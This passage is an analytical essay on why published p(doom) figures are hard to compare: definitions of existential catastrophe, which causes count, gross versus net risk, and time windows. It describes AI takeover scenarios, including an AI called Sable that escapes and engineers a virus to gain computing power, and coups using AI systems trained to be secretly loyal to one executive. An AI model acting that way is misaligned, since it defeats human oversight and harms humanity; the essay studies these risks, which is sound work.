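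Ord also meant to include losses that nobody would notice. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his example of a world that locks in the present state of civilisation and gives up further technology forever. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at first, but the long-term result may be terrible. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, saying only that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe.

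"Potential" needs a definition, and Greaves tests the options on another dictatorship. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the regime has destroyed none of it, even though people have lost nearly all their chance of reaching that future. If the good future was certain before the takeover, and is worth 100 while the regime is worth 0, the expected value has fallen from 100 to 1.

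Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used almost the same example to argue against Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent. Under his requirement, if people eventually escaped, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not have been permanent. Judged by expected value, the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened, and the escape was a separate event of enormous good luck.

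Potential might instead mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves rejects this reading because many of the catastrophes that worry people, such as a dictatorship, consist of humanity acting badly, and assuming the best possible policy rules these out. The only remaining reading that handles her cases is expected value, so she would rather define existential catastrophe that way and stop talking about potential.

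Bostrom's definition mixes the two kinds. In 2012 he divided existential risk into four classes. Two are descriptive: human extinction, and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology it could. He defines the other two by value. In a "flawed realisation", humanity reaches that level of technology but can never achieve more than a small part of the value open to it. In a "subsequent ruination", it begins well and later loses its prospects. He includes every premature extinction, even one that some moral theories would consider fairly harmless.

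A definition that names an event still depends partly on values, because someone has to choose which events to name. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to the stagnation class for this reason. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe under it, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt, surely rightly, that many people would see those two futures as comparable.

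### Humans keep the solar system

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, gave an example there of how much "doom" and existential catastrophe can differ. In his scenario, AI systems take control and leave humans the solar system, but keep the rest of the reachable universe, around four billion galaxies. People might live safely and comfortably for millions of years, and many forecasters would not call this doom. But Nesov considers it an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have permanently lost nearly everything it could have had.

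He concluded that a p(doom) of 20%, which sounds optimistic when quoted alone, is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. The 20% would cover extinction and other horrors, and another 70–78% would cover futures in which people survive but get only a small part of the universe. That leaves only 2–10% for futures in which humanity keeps most of what it could have had.

Nesov suspected that some people benefit from the confusion, since a low p(doom) is much easier to defend than a low probability of existential catastrophe. He mentioned Ben Mann of Anthropic, who had put x-risk at 0–10% in an interview. That is an ordinary view if Mann meant extinction, but under Bostrom's definition it is the much stronger claim that humanity will probably keep nearly all its prospects.

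The arithmetic is right. The replies were mostly about whether the solar system case belongs in the total. One commenter said that people judge the future against what they have now, and that since nobody has four billion galaxies to lose, it is absurd to put missing out on them in the same category as everyone's violent death. Nesov answered that the galaxies are there for humanity to settle unless it gives them up. He added that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on which futures a speaker finds likely, because people with different forecasts need the word to talk to each other.

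Another commenter thought that a future with 1% of humanity's potential could still be unbelievably good, and reserved "existential catastrophe" for losing more than about 99.999%. Nesov's solar system future would still count as a catastrophe by that measure if value grows in proportion to resources, because one star out of four billion galaxies is far less than the remaining 0.001%. But the commenter also proposed a threshold based on recent history, a thousand times the value of the happiest billion lives in 2024, or about a trillion very happy lives. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 more human lives if a billion people at a time lived on it for another billion years. If those lives were as happy, the solar system future would pass this second test ten thousand times over.

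The strongest objection to Nesov's argument relies on the wording of Bostrom's definition, which covers intelligent life that originated on Earth. AI systems built by humans fit that description, so if they do something worthwhile with the other galaxies, most of the potential survives. The commenter who raised this objection thought they probably would, because AI systems that chose to leave humans a solar system could not have completely alien values.

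I would put less weight on that last step because sparing humans might take very few resources, which is the reason Nesov himself gives for expecting survivors. A slight regard for people could be enough for AI systems to spare them, even if the systems' other plans were not good. The same commenter guessed that most people who accept the solar system future would call it doom if the AI turned everything else into paperclips.

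### The step from losing control to losing value

The AI successors in the opening example are a problem for anyone who treats takeover as automatically catastrophic. Ord, like Bostrom, didn't use "humanity" to mean only our own species. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him saying that his focus on humanity isn't supposed to exclude the value of other animals or of successors. Whether a takeover would destroy most of the future's value is therefore a separate question from whether one will happen.

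Carlsmith separates the event from the judgment of its value. He breaks the argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and gives each a probability. The first five are about what will happen, ending with AI systems permanently disempowering more or less all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives the sixth premise 95%, and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

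Someone who agreed with his first five premises but gave the sixth a 50% probability would expect the same things to happen as he does, but would end up with just over half his final figure.

Carlsmith considers some reasons for a lower number. One is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals because those goals are right. He doesn't believe this, and points out that an AI built to lose at chess doesn't come to see that it ought to win as it gets smarter. He takes more seriously the possibilities that the AI systems that took over would be conscious and happy, or would share enough human values to create a decent future, but he doesn't examine them at length.

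He also limits the premise to disempowerment that humans did not intend. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right if people understood what they were choosing. Two futures could therefore look identical in the year 3000, with AI systems in charge and people living well, but his premise would apply only to the one in which humans had not intended to give up power.

The word "disempowerment" also covers very different losses. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

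Bales mostly leaves open how bad disempowerment in each sense would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) infers from his analysis that many of these outcomes could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's 95% is easy to accept for permanent incapacitation but harder to accept for the 30% future in the opening example, in which people are disenfranchised but live well.

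### Futures that survive and fall short

Judging a future by its value can also raise p(doom) above the probability of any familiar disaster. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that humanity could survive, prosper and stay in control, yet achieve only a small part of its potential value. A very good future may be hard to reach, because a civilisation that got one big moral question wrong, such as how to treat digital minds, could lose most of that value while its citizens thought everything was going well.

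MacAskill's conclusion is about whether to prioritize survival or a better future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect to achieve 10% of the best it could do. The expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk of extinction unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

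A flawed future counts as an existential catastrophe only if people could no longer put it right. Bostrom's "flawed realisation" covers only futures that are beyond repair, such as a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Convergence Analysis likewise separates existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The two could be hard to tell apart in practice, because an observer would see an uncorrected mistake in both cases.

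The forecaster in the opening example gave a 60% chance to a good future run by humans. Suppose that, after reading MacAskill, she decides half of those futures would permanently miss most of the value they could have had. If she counts that half as doom, along with both kinds of takeover, her figure rises from 40% to 70%. She still thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, which few people who heard "70%" would guess.

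### What each kind of definition costs

People can check whether the event in a descriptive definition has happened. Two forecasters who share no moral views could count the dead and agree on whether a tenth of humanity had died, but nobody can observe a loss of expected value. Cremer and Kemp complain that the evaluative definitions are too ambiguous for replicable risk assessments, because they don't specify how large the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. They also report that the media repeatedly present Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. They want researchers to study the risk of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

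The drawback of a descriptive definition is that it leaves cases out. Greaves found no purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe in the literature except extinction, which she had judged too narrow. One could add a descriptive definition of disempowerment, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes some way towards providing one. It rates human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, and requires that survivors have permanently lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. But the rating depends on the chosen method of assessment, and "meaningful" still needs interpretation. A society in which people vote on everything except the AI systems' use of other planets might get a high score from one assessor and a low score from another.

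Adding a descriptive condition to an evaluative definition has the same drawback on a smaller scale. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the 21st century, creates more people than are expected to live after 2200 and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes back to normal. If the rest of the future is worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, the expected value has dropped to 0, the same loss as from extinction. But humanity's prospects after 2200 are as good as ever.

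This is why Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her preferred definition. It excludes the sadist and keeps attention on realistic cases, nearly all of which would lower the value of the whole future. She acknowledges that anyone who narrows a definition this way relies on their own beliefs about what is realistic and important, and that others may think it leaves out something that matters. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering, for example, could reasonably call the sadist's century the worst event in her paper.

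Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, partly because scientists often avoid evaluative language. She doubts this, because scientists can define existential catastrophe evaluatively, use that definition to decide which events deserve attention, and then study those events in descriptive terms. For example, they could investigate how a regime might use AI to make itself permanent, even if they hadn't agreed on how bad that would be.

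She also doesn't think that a descriptive definition helps people who disagree about values. They can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but still disagree about how bad those events are. If they use an evaluative definition instead, they agree on how bad an existential catastrophe is but disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear reason to prefer either kind of definition.

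That seems right for a discussion between philosophers, who can explain what they mean as they go. It is less convincing for a published p(doom), which usually reaches readers without the explanation. If two forecasters estimate the probability of extinction and one says 10% and the other 40%, they expect different things to happen. If they give those figures for existential catastrophe instead, they may expect the same things and differ only about whether an AI civilisation would be worth having. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who proposed the expected-value definition, recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what a speaker means.

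A forecaster can cover every case without hiding her values in a total if she publishes the 10%, the 30% and the 60% with a description of each future. Readers who disagree with her about AI successors or human self-government can then work out their own p(doom) from her forecast, which they could not do if she published only the 40% total.

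## Which causes count

A forecaster can define doom exactly without saying which causes her figure covers. Hubinger, for instance, did not say which causes his 10% included. News reports often mention only two causes. Scribner, for example, describes people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Researchers also worry about coups, wars over AI and slow damage to society.

### Five causes

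Most discussion among AI safety researchers has been about misaligned AI taking control. Such an AI would seize power because humans might otherwise stop it from pursuing its goals. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, retells one version of this scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. It then makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans as it pursues its goals.

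In misuse, the AI system may be working exactly as designed when people use it to make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

A small group, perhaps of company executives, officials or army officers, could also use AI to seize power.

Competition over AI could start a war. A government that feared falling behind forever might bomb a rival's data centres, and the fighting might turn nuclear.

Slow social damage includes gradual disempowerment and the accumulating disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

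Researchers divide these causes differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* classifies every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than autonomous AI as misuse, including a war of extinction fought with aligned AI. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which polled 75 researchers in 2020, listed war and misuse as separate options. Someone who expects such a war could therefore report a high risk from misuse under the first classification and a low one under the second.

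The categories can also overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same outcome twice. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives more detail on the MIT study behind Scribner's chart. The category for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) included weapons development, but cyberattacks and weapons also had their own category (21%). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%, which adds up to at least 180%, so those risks can't all be mutually exclusive.

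Some disasters may have no main cause. The essay on 2030 has a category called "hot mess" for cases in which many factors combine to ruin things and nobody can single one out. Its author guesses that if AGI goes badly, it will go badly in this way. A forecaster who estimates the risk from each cause separately and adds up the results could easily leave out such disasters.

### Two tests of causation

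A disaster meets the direct-agent test if AI itself planned and carried out the main steps that led to it. It meets the but-for test, which courts use to decide who is liable for an injury, if it would not have happened without AI.

A prediction market called *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* used the direct-agent test. A disaster counted if a person told an AI to cause one and left the details to it, but not if the person was in control and used the AI as a "research assistant". Someone asked whether the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 would have counted if a chatbot had written the bug. One participant hesitated to put all the blame on AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code.

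The 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted catastrophes that AI causes directly. It also counted those in which AI is a significant risk factor and "no catastrophe would have occurred" without it.

Suppose a small group makes a pathogen with an AI system's help and releases it, and the pandemic kills most of humanity. The answers depend on what the AI did and on what the group could have done without it:

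| What happened | Was AI the direct agent? | Would there have been no pandemic without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explained a step the group could not have worked out | No | Yes |
| A chatbot saved the group's trained virologist a few weeks | No | No |
| The group told an AI agent to cause a pandemic, and had no other way to do it | Yes | Yes |
| The group told an AI agent to cause a pandemic, but its virologist would have managed anyway | Yes | No |

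The direct-agent test is easier to apply because investigators could read the chat logs. The but-for test requires guessing what would have happened without the chatbot, and a forecaster has to express that guess as a probability. Suppose the group had a 2% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with the chatbot. If the chatbot never spoils an attempt that would have worked, AI accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points. A forecaster who uses the but-for test should then include 80% of the risk from this group in her p(doom), while one who uses the direct-agent test should include none of it.

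Other definitions fall between the two tests. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI systems. Whoever judged the pandemic would have to decide whether the chatbot had contributed more than the people who released the pathogen. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has a weaker requirement. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law excludes information people could get in much the same form elsewhere. A chatbot that only repeated a textbook would not count, for roughly the same reason it would fail the but-for test.

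Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had no rule for classifying a catastrophe that involved both AI and an engineered pathogen. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported separate estimates for the two causes. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance. But teams also listed bioweapons among the ways AI could kill people. A pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help fits under both headings, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.8% involves AI.

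### How far the choice moves a figure

A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the odds that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It is the product of five estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The reviewer gave 90% to people building superintelligent agents, 30% to ordinary training failing to align them, 30% to better methods failing too, 40% to nobody shutting the project down after a near miss, and 80% to the AI being able to kill or disempower everyone:

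0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

In addition to the 2.6% labelled p(doom), the reviewer gave about an 8% chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two don't overlap, the total is about 10.6%, roughly four times the p(doom) figure. The reviewer called 2.6% the estimate of a "rosy optimist", a description few people would apply to 10.6%.

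The reviewer's reasons for optimism, which apply mostly to the smaller number, are reasons to think that training will produce AI that behaves as its makers want. This does little to stop people who want something terrible. It might even help them, since a would-be dictator needs AI that follows orders reliably. Measures against one cause can make another worse. The essay on 2030 points out that restricting advanced models to a few trusted parties may prevent misuse but concentrates power.

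Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, divided the risk more evenly. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, from 2023, he attributed only around half of existential risk from AI to misalignment. On that view, a figure that covers misalignment alone should be about half of one that covers everything. (He also gave 1–10% for extinction by 2100, but halving that would mix two outcomes.)

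The 2020 survey had a similar result. Researchers assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimated the probability that each scenario was responsible. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over or steers the future. The medians for war and misuse were each between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%, the highest for any single option. Individual answers varied so much that every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. So no standard multiplier can convert a misalignment figure into a figure for all causes.

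### The Future Fund's question

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Its announcement named two dangers: humans could lose control to AI systems, and people with an advantage in AI could gain massive power and misuse it.

The prize question covered only one of these dangers. The fund put a 15% probability, given AGI by 2070, on humanity going extinct or drastically curtailing its potential "due to loss of control of AGI". An essay that moved this to 7% or 35% would win $500,000. An essay that proved an AI-backed dictatorship was far more likely than an AI takeover might have won nothing, because the fund had given no probability for dictatorship. One reader wanted to enter an estimate for concentration of power but found no question about it on the list. FTX soon went bankrupt,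 and the prizes very probably went unpaid.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran a successor contest that was also limited to loss of control. It wrote that its judges put the probability of "existential catastrophe" at about 5% to 50%, without repeating that limit. Anyone who quotes that sentence alone will probably take the range to include misuse, war and coups, but the judges may have been considering only loss of control.

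### Coups with AI's help

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, calls the risk of a small group seizing power with AI "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal might otherwise stop a coup.

The report describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could insist that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to that person, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the ones they help build, until armed forces around the country are using disloyal systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's robots. Plotters might need only a fraction of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from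 intervening.

Many earlier figures leave out the risk that people use AI to stage a coup. The Future Fund's figure excludes it, as does Carlsmith's, which covers only AI systems that seek power themselves. The 2020 survey had no separate option for a coup, so respondents who worried about one had to put it under misuse or "other scenarios".

Secret loyalties also complicate the definition of an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts a takeover only if the AI systems go badly against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. A coup by systems secretly loyal to one executive would not count, even if they betrayed the company that built them, because the executive controls them. Commenters on the coups report raised a harder case, in which the AI systems are certain to end up in charge but keep a human leader for a while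 because it is convenient for international politics, and the leader sincerely believes the coup was their own. This looks like an AI takeover under Redwood Research's definition, though outsiders might be unable to tell for years.

A coup might also change the chance of an AI takeover. One commenter argued that a coup could make a takeover less likely by ending the race between companies, which creates much of the risk. Another replied that a plotter seizing power would have to trust AI systems when few humans could check them, which would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take over. So preventing a coup that had a 5% probability would not necessarily lower total p(doom) by five percentage points.

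### Gross and net risk

AI may also prevent catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development, detecting outbreaks or helping governments avoid a war. The essay on 2030 expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because AI makes fixing bugs cheap and gives even small organisations round-the-clock protection. It is less sure that AI will favour defenders against biological weapons.

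Gross risk is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Net risk is the difference AI makes to the probability of catastrophe from any cause:

Net risk = P(catastrophe | advanced AI) − P(catastrophe | no advanced AI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity would face a 6% risk of existential catastrophe this century without advanced AI, mostly from pandemics and wars. She thinks AI would halve that to 3% but add a 10% risk of its own. Her total with AI is 13%, counting each catastrophe once, so she puts AI's gross risk at 10% and its net risk at 7 percentage points. A second forecaster agrees, except that he puts AI's own risk at 2%. His total with AI is 5%, which makes the net risk minus 1 point, so he believes that building AI makes humanity safer even though his p(doom) is 2%.

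Almost nobody who states a p(doom) says whether they have subtracted the catastrophes AI would prevent. Most figures are probably gross, since people usually estimate how likely AI is to cause doom. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a 2026 guide to breaking down the estimate, is unusual in making its first branch the net question of whether AI makes existential catastrophe more likely at all.

Subtracting the risk AI would prevent from the risk it would cause matters much more for some outcomes than for others. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nuclear weapons and pathogens about 0.09% together. Even if AI eliminated those other risks, it would offset less than a quarter of the risk it causes. For the death of over a tenth of humanity, they gave AI 2.13% and the other two 5.8% together, so AI would only have to prevent about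 37% of those disasters to offset its own risk. The comparison is rough because the forecasts for nuclear weapons and pathogens presumably already allow for some effect from AI.

By contrast, the 2020 survey counted AI's missed benefits as harm. Its definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that never built AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. The survey's organisers confirmed that they had intended this, though they weren't sure respondents had understood it. Another reader objected that the question combined the risks of too much AI and too little. Under this definition, if nobody built the AI in the example above, half of the 6% risk would still count as catastrophe due to AI.

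## The time window

A forecaster who has settled on an outcome and a list of causes still has to give an end date. A later date can only raise the probability or leave it the same, because a catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100:

P(doom by 2030) ≤ P(doom by 2050) ≤ P(doom by 2100) ≤ P(doom ever)

An event cannot be less likely to happen by 2050 than by 2030, because the longer window includes the shorter one. One participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament complained about how many others gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

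### Windows in use

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in forecasting smaller disasters as well as the largest ones, because people will survive to count the smaller ones and might learn something about the larger risks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduced a dashboard of such forecasts, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Four leading AI models give probabilities for harms of many sizes over windows from six months to the end of the century, and AIRO publishes the median. The institute also puts similar questions to a panel of human experts.

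These are some of the windows people have used, with the year or month of each estimate:

| Window | Forecaster | Estimate | Event | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | AIRO | 0.47% | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | September 2026 |
| Within a decade | Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills everyone | September 2026 |
| By the end of 2050 | AIRO | 6% | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | September 2026 |
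| By 2070 | Carlsmith | about 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | April 2021 |
| By 2100 | The institute's expert panel | 5% | AI-caused catastrophe on the same scale as AIRO's | May–June 2026 |
| Within 100 years | Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2020 |
| Ever | AI researchers in a survey (median) | 5% | An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2017 |

People also talk about the next thirty years, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked about the next thousand years. For the thirty-year window, 2050 is the closest date here. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

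Ord and Hubinger both gave 10%, but Hubinger's estimate covers a window a tenth as long and a narrower outcome, so the matching percentages don't mean they agree.

Carlsmith chose his date partly to keep himself honest, as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether he was right.

Grey and Segerie point out that many published figures have no time window. Their own list of well-known estimates includes Christiano's 46% but omits its limit of ten years after powerful AI arrives. The end date of his window depends on when that happens, so it would be 2038 if such AI arrives in 2028 and 2070 if it arrives in 2060.

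### A steady risk

It is tempting to convert a figure from one window to another by scaling it. Suppose Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10%, and humanity faced the same risk in every later decade. It would survive each decade with probability 0.9. There are about 7.4 decades between September 2026 and 2100, so the risk by 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

The answer is not 74%, because each decade's 10% applies only to the futures in which humanity has lasted that long.

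The risk of an asteroid strike is roughly the same from one decade to the next. But in many arguments about superintelligence, the danger comes from a single transition. Someone could expect that transition before 2036 and think humanity would be fairly safe if it got through. If they put the risk for the decade at 10%, their figure for the period up to 2100 might be 11%.

So a 10% risk within a decade is compatible with both 11% and 54% by 2100. Nobody can convert Hubinger's estimate to a different time window without knowing how he thinks the risk is spread over time, and he didn't say.

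AIRO asks the same question for several windows, so its answers can be split into periods. The models gave 12.3% by 2100, in addition to the 0.47% and 6% for the earlier dates. If no catastrophe has happened before a period begins, the risk within it works out as follows:

| Period | Risk in the period | Average risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
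| 2051 to 2100 | 6.7% | 1.4% |

By these numbers, the 2030s and 2040s are the most dangerous decades. If the risk were steady, the 0.47% figure would imply about 2.6% by 2050, less than half the models' median. This breakdown by period is rough, because each figure is a median and the four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### A risk that arrives with AGI

If the danger comes with AGI, a better model multiplies the chance that AGI exists by a certain date by the risk it brings:

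P(doom by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(doom | AGI)

A forecaster might give doom a 30% probability if anyone builds AGI, and put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2030, 70% by 2050 and 95% ever. Her p(doom) would then be 6% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 28.5% ever.

Now suppose she sees a run of impressive results and raises her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 to 60%. Her p(doom) by 2030 triples from 6% to 18%, although she thinks AGI is exactly as dangerous as before. If she still gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving eventually, her figure for "ever" stays the same.

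Under this model, someone can also have a very low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. They might think that today's language models will not lead to AGI, but that AGI will be very hard to align once it is built. If they give AGI a 2% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, and doom a 50% chance given AGI, their p(doom) is 40% by 2100 but only 1% by 2030, so they would sound like a sceptic in a debate about this decade.

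Carlsmith's estimate has this structure. His first premise is that it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. He gave that 65%. The probabilities for his other five premises multiply to about 7.9%, so

0.65 × 0.079 ≈ 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that its numbers are for 2070 "in particular", and that they would be higher for a later date or if one assumed that someone builds the systems it describes. It invites readers with other views on timing to substitute their own. A reader who is certain that the systems will be feasible by 2070 gets about 8%.

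By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen to over 10%. Earlier timing can hardly account for the whole increase, since even certainty about the first premise would have raised his estimate only to 8%. He had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the later premises.

The model leaves out two complications, the first of which is the delay between AGI and a takeover. If a takeover would come five years after AGI, then AGI in 2029 adds nothing to the risk of a takeover by 2030, and a forecaster who multiplies the two probabilities will overstate her near-term figure.

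The other is that AGI may be more dangerous if it comes soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what its expert panel thought about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

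| Window | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Rapid progress multiplies the nearest figure most, as one would expect if it mainly brings the danger forward. But the two columns are still a factor of five apart in 2100, and the gap should be smaller if that were the only effect, since the slow world would have had seventy more years to catch up. Some of the experts may doubt that the slow world would reach such powerful AI this century. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists also agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The forecaster who moved AGI forward should therefore probably have raised her 30% too, and her p(doom) by 2030 would then have more than tripled.

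### When views on timing change

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a shift in AGI forecasts over five years, from around mid-century towards the near term. In one large survey of experts, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116, but is still outside any window that ends in 2100. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with full automation would therefore put much less of it in this century than someone who thinks it begins with high-level machine intelligence.

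The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, regularly updates its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, a change of more than a year since the group's forecast three months earlier.

The change that November was larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a probability below 4% to that much acceleration by November.

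They responded by moving their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

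Someone who accepts that range and thinks doom is 30% likely once such AI exists should put the risk from AI that arrives before 2028 at between 10.5% and 19.5%. If they had previously given such an early arrival a 10% chance, their figure would have been 3%. The METR estimate that caused the change was about the speed of research and contained no new evidence that AI would turn on people. Lifland and colleagues think the situation is dangerous because companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, but a reader can accept their dates without accepting that judgement.

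Ord and Carlsmith made their estimates when expectations about the timing of advanced AI were very different. In 2021 Carlsmith thought there was a 35% chance that the AI systems he had in mind would still be infeasible in 2070. A superhuman AI researcher would come close to his description, and Lifland and colleagues expect one next year. Quoting his 5% without its date attributes to him a view of timing that he may have given up long ago.

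Even a recent figure can go out of date. AIRO's estimate for 2050 was 6% on September 10, 2026, but Harford put it at under 5% in a column written a couple of weeks after Hubinger's post. The dashboard updates regularly, so both figures may have been right when they were written.

A window with a fixed end date also gets shorter every year, while "within the next decade" always covers ten years. If the risk were a steady 10% per decade, the 54% estimate for 2100 would fall to 41% by 2050, assuming humanity had survived until then, because only five decades would remain. A forecaster who said "10% within the next decade" in 2026 could truthfully say the same thing in 2050.

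### Windows that change in retelling

Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by 2036. On September 16, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted those words correctly but then restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger's phrase is easy to confuse with one in Coxon's post, which Axios printed directly above Hubinger's reply. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

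The end of 2030 was a little over four years away when Hubinger posted. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means only about 4.4% by then. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the decade, so the restatement more than doubled his claim. If the danger instead comes with a single transition, the error is small if he expects superintelligence in 2028 and very large if he expects it in 2034. Shendruk's main complaint, that the number is a hunch with no data behind it, applies equally to either window.

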